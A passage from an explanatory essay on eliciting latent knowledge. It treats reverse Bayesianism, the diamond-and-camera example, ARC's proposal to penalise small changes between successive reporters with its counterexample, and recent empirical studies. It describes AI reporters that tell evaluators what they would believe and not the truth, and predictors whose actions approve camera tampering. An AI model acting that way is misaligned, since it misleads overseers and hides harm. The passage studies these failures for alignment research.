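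Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, finds the rule more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for ones that transform how someone sees the world. He also points out that the rule doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is, and shows that this can matter if people are slightly unsure of their old beliefs. Suppose you are 90% confident that a claim has a probability of 1/2, and 10% confident that it has a probability of 2/3. You act on the view you trust most, so you use 1/2. You then become aware of something new, and there are ten equally good ways to extend the first view but only one way to extend the second. Each extension of the first view gets 9% of your confidence and the extension of the second gets 10%, so you switch to 2/3.

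The switch happens because you act on a single view. If you averaged the views instead, the claim would have a probability of about 0.52 both before and after the discovery.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for growing awareness. A new possibility can alter how old statements relate to each other, so no clear line separates the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. They accept that reverse Bayesianism works when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones in question. Stefánsson has since argued, in a talk based on further work with Steele, that rationality strictly limits how people can expect their beliefs to change when they know a discovery is coming.

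The hospital can correct poorly chosen probabilities later, because its records will show how often a racing pulse comes from a drug reaction. But the developers would have to ask the hospital whether a fetus should count as a second patient before the assistant acts on either answer, since the records can't settle that question.

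## Extending the reading of a concept in small steps

Developers who keep training an assistant for years could save many versions along the way and adjust how they read each goal concept a little at a time, rather than carrying the concepts from the assistant's first model of the world to its last in one jump. Researchers have considered this as an answer to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report information that it uses internally but that its ordinary outputs don't show.

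### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a building that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions that lead to footage they like.

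Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it. People would approve these actions because the predicted footage looks fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering in its internal state. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

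People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the room into human terms, so it reports the theft even if the footage shows the diamond in place. A human simulator estimates what a person would believe after watching the footage, so it reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

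The hospital could have the same problem. Suppose a healthy relative is wearing a patient's home sensor, and the assistant represents this because the movement pattern doesn't fit the patient. The readings on the chart look normal. A direct translator would report that they come from somebody else, while a simulator of the pharmacist would report that the patient is doing well.

### Penalising the change instead of the whole

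Both reporters give the same answers in training, so developers need another way to make training favour the direct translator. One option is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a large model of how people reason about the world, but this model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. A direct translator can be short for a simple predictor, but it may have to grow as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones.

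Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor models every cell, while people see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator.

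The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that might avoid this, which came from three of the winning entries in a contest run by the organisation where Christiano and colleagues worked. Developers would train a series of gradually more complex predictors, M₁ to M_N, with reporters R₁ to R_N. They would then penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. In simplified form, training would minimise

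errors on answers people can check + λ × complexity of the change from Rₖ to Rₖ₊₁

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. M₁ is simple, so a direct translator should be the simplest reporter for it. Each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, so a small correction keeps the translation accurate. Switching to a human simulator would mean adding the whole model of human reasoning at once, and this costs the same however small the step is.

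Suppose a human simulator takes 100 units to describe, a direct translator for M₁ takes 20, and each new predictor adds 5 to the translator. By M₁₈ the translator takes 105 units, so a penalty on the whole reporter would favour the simulator from then on. A penalty on only the change is 5 units for the translator and 100 for the simulator at every step, so it still favours the translator at M₉₇, when the translator takes 500 units in total. This works only if the steps are small. If the developers kept only every 25th predictor, each correction would take 125 units and the penalty would favour the simulator at the first step.

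The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

### A new mode at low weight

Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second "mode", or way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, one mode could update every cell. Another could track gliders, patterns of five live cells that move one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where a lone glider will be after 400 steps, the first mode has to update the cells 400 times, while the second moves the glider 100 squares along its diagonal.

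The predictor could start by averaging the two modes, with 99% of the weight on cells and 1% on gliders, and slowly shift weight to gliders as training continues. Its predictions would change smoothly. The old translation stays correct for the cell mode, but it looks for patterns of live cells, and the glider mode has only a list of positions and directions. The reporter therefore needs a second translation, and that translation is just as complex when the glider mode has 1% of the weight as when it has 99%.

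The counterexample concerns modes that are harder to translate than a person is to simulate, unlike gliders, which are easy to translate. Suppose translating the new mode takes 300 units and simulating a person takes 100, as before. The reporter could also leave the new mode out, which takes 0 units but causes errors. If these errors add a penalty of 1,000 units multiplied by the new mode's weight, and the other two options cause no errors, the totals are as follows.

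| Weight of the new mode | Leave it out | Simulate a person | Translate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| 15% | 150 | 100 | 300 |
| 40% | 400 | 100 | 300 |

Training leaves the new mode out at first, then adds a human simulator once the weight passes 10%. Translation doesn't become a better option than leaving the mode out until the weight reaches 30%, and by then the simulator is already in place. Smaller steps don't help, because translation takes 300 units however slowly the weight rises.

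The resulting reporter translates the old mode and simulates a person for the new one. At the hospital, the assistant might first model each patient separately, then acquire a mode that predicts readings from patterns across all the sensors and doesn't represent individual patients. Whether the reporter revealed that a relative was wearing the sensor would then depend on which mode had produced the prediction. Armstrong recommends going back to the original labels when a concept splits, but going back to the pharmacist's labels wouldn't expose this problem, because both parts of the reporter agree with them.

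### What the counterexample assumes

The predictor might contain its own translation between the modes. It could model crowded parts of the grid with cells and empty parts with gliders, and turn a glider into cells when it reaches a crowded part. The reporter could then combine this conversion with the old translation. The Alignment Research Center replies that it is already considering cases where direct translation is more complex than either mode. If each mode takes 200 units and a conversion takes 300, the predictor would probably improve more by spending those 300 units on the new mode, until that mode replaced the old one. This further assumption seems less plausible if the predictor often needs both modes for a single prediction.

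The figures in the table also assume that a translation is useless until it is complete. Suppose instead that it comes in pieces of 30 units, each of which halves the remaining errors. The first piece is worth adding once the new mode's weight passes 6%, the second at 12%, the third at 24% and the fourth at 48%. The remaining errors never count for as much as the 100 units for a simulator, so the reporter keeps translating. Small steps matter because if the weight jumped straight to 50%, the simulator would have the lowest total. The proposal could therefore still work for new modes that developers can translate piece by piece.

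The assumption that simulating a human takes 100 units also favours the proposal. A predictor that models people already contains much of what a human simulator needs, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse it. If reuse reduced the 100 units to 4, simulation would take fewer units than even an ordinary correction, which takes 5, and the argument for small steps would fail even if no new mode appeared.

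Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they find one plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They worry that a method which works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. By this standard the counterexample is enough to reject the proposal, because developers can't rely on the proposal to work regardless of what the predictor learns. But the counterexample doesn't show how often real predictors acquire modes that are hard to translate. Real training also doesn't search all possible reporters for the one with the shortest description, so it could find a direct translator even when a simulator would be simpler, or a simulator even when a direct translator would be simpler.

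The Alignment Research Center has since worked on a different approach, which looks for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output. The Center illustrates this with the example of identifying gliders in the Game of Life.

### An impossibility theorem

A later result shows how much depends on the penalty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so nobody has to translate between concepts. They prove that training can still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, even if all the evaluator's feedback is correct. This can happen whenever the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method does not favor some equally capable systems over others.

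The result is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn. Every system that earns the best possible reward is then a simulator. For example, if the pharmacist always overlooked double doses when a drug appeared under two brand names, a reporter would have to overlook them too to get full marks.

The theorem doesn't rule out training a series of reporters, because that method has a preference for small changes. But it does mean that this preference has to accomplish what feedback on the answers can't.

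Developers could also raise the quality of the feedback in small steps. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under a range of evaluation standards, tells it which one applies, then asks it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. The hospital might label some answers after the pharmacist has spent a minute on them and others after an hour, then ask for the answer that unlimited time would give. The Alignment Research Center considered similar proposals in its contest and expected a model to learn how the evaluators in its training data behave. Such a model would have no reason to answer well for an evaluator who could not have produced any of that data.

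### Modes in trained networks

Real networks can use several methods for one task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks used at least two algorithms, and which one they learned changed sharply as the researchers varied the network's design. Many ran several imperfect copies of the same algorithm in parallel. The networks were trained separately, though, so the sharp changes don't show what happens as one network keeps learning.

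*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) comes closer to the counterexample. It described trained models as combinations of four algorithms and found that the balance between them shifted during training, sometimes suddenly and sometimes slowly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that large language models also combine methods, using three mechanisms to retrieve which things in a text belong together. One of these relies on the order in which the groups appear.

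But different algorithms may not need different translations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both algorithms for clock arithmetic carry out the same abstract procedure, so a reporter that read the networks at that level might need only one translation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared snapshots of language models from their original training and found that some features lasted from an early snapshot to a late one, while others appeared in only one. The counterexample depends on how hard a new mode is to translate compared with simulating a person, which none of these experiments measured.

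### Chains of models

Several experiments have tested a different kind of small step, in which each model in a chain trains a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that using models of intermediate size helped on chess puzzles, especially for larger students, but concluded that this alone wouldn't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), an intermediate model also reduced deception, defined there as a strong model misbehaving in cases its weak supervisor didn't know about.

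More recent results are mixed on whether chains help. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a chain of models on strategy games, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The chain ended with a score of 48.2 when the researchers filtered out unreliable labels at each step, and 39.1 when they didn't. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every chain did slightly worse than training the large model directly from the smallest one. At 14 billion parameters, the chain scored 76.8% and direct training scored 77.7%.

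In all these chains, models learned from a smaller model's outputs. Nobody adapted a reporter from one model's activations to the next, so the results provide little evidence about whether a direct translator would remain one when adapted this way.

### Reporters that answer from their own knowledge

Researchers have built something like reporters for language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Such a model can fail in much the same way as a human simulator, by inferring the original text and answering from its own knowledge.

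Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama trained to read activations answered 64% correctly on average, as did the ordinary version, which saw only the text. With Ministral, the reader scored 61% and the ordinary version 68%. Good results on questions like these therefore don't show that a reader is translating activations. When Li and colleagues made the reader's knowledge differ from that of the model whose activations it read, its answers often reflected its own knowledge.

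A better test uses information that the text doesn't contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can beat reading the conversation only for such information, such as a secret that developers have trained into the model. The hospital could train a copy of its assistant on an invented drug interaction, keep the interaction out of the reporter's training, and see whether the reporter reveals it when the assistant processes an order for the two drugs. It would have to test ward orders and home orders separately, because a reporter that translates the assistant's old mode could still be simulating the pharmacist for the new one.
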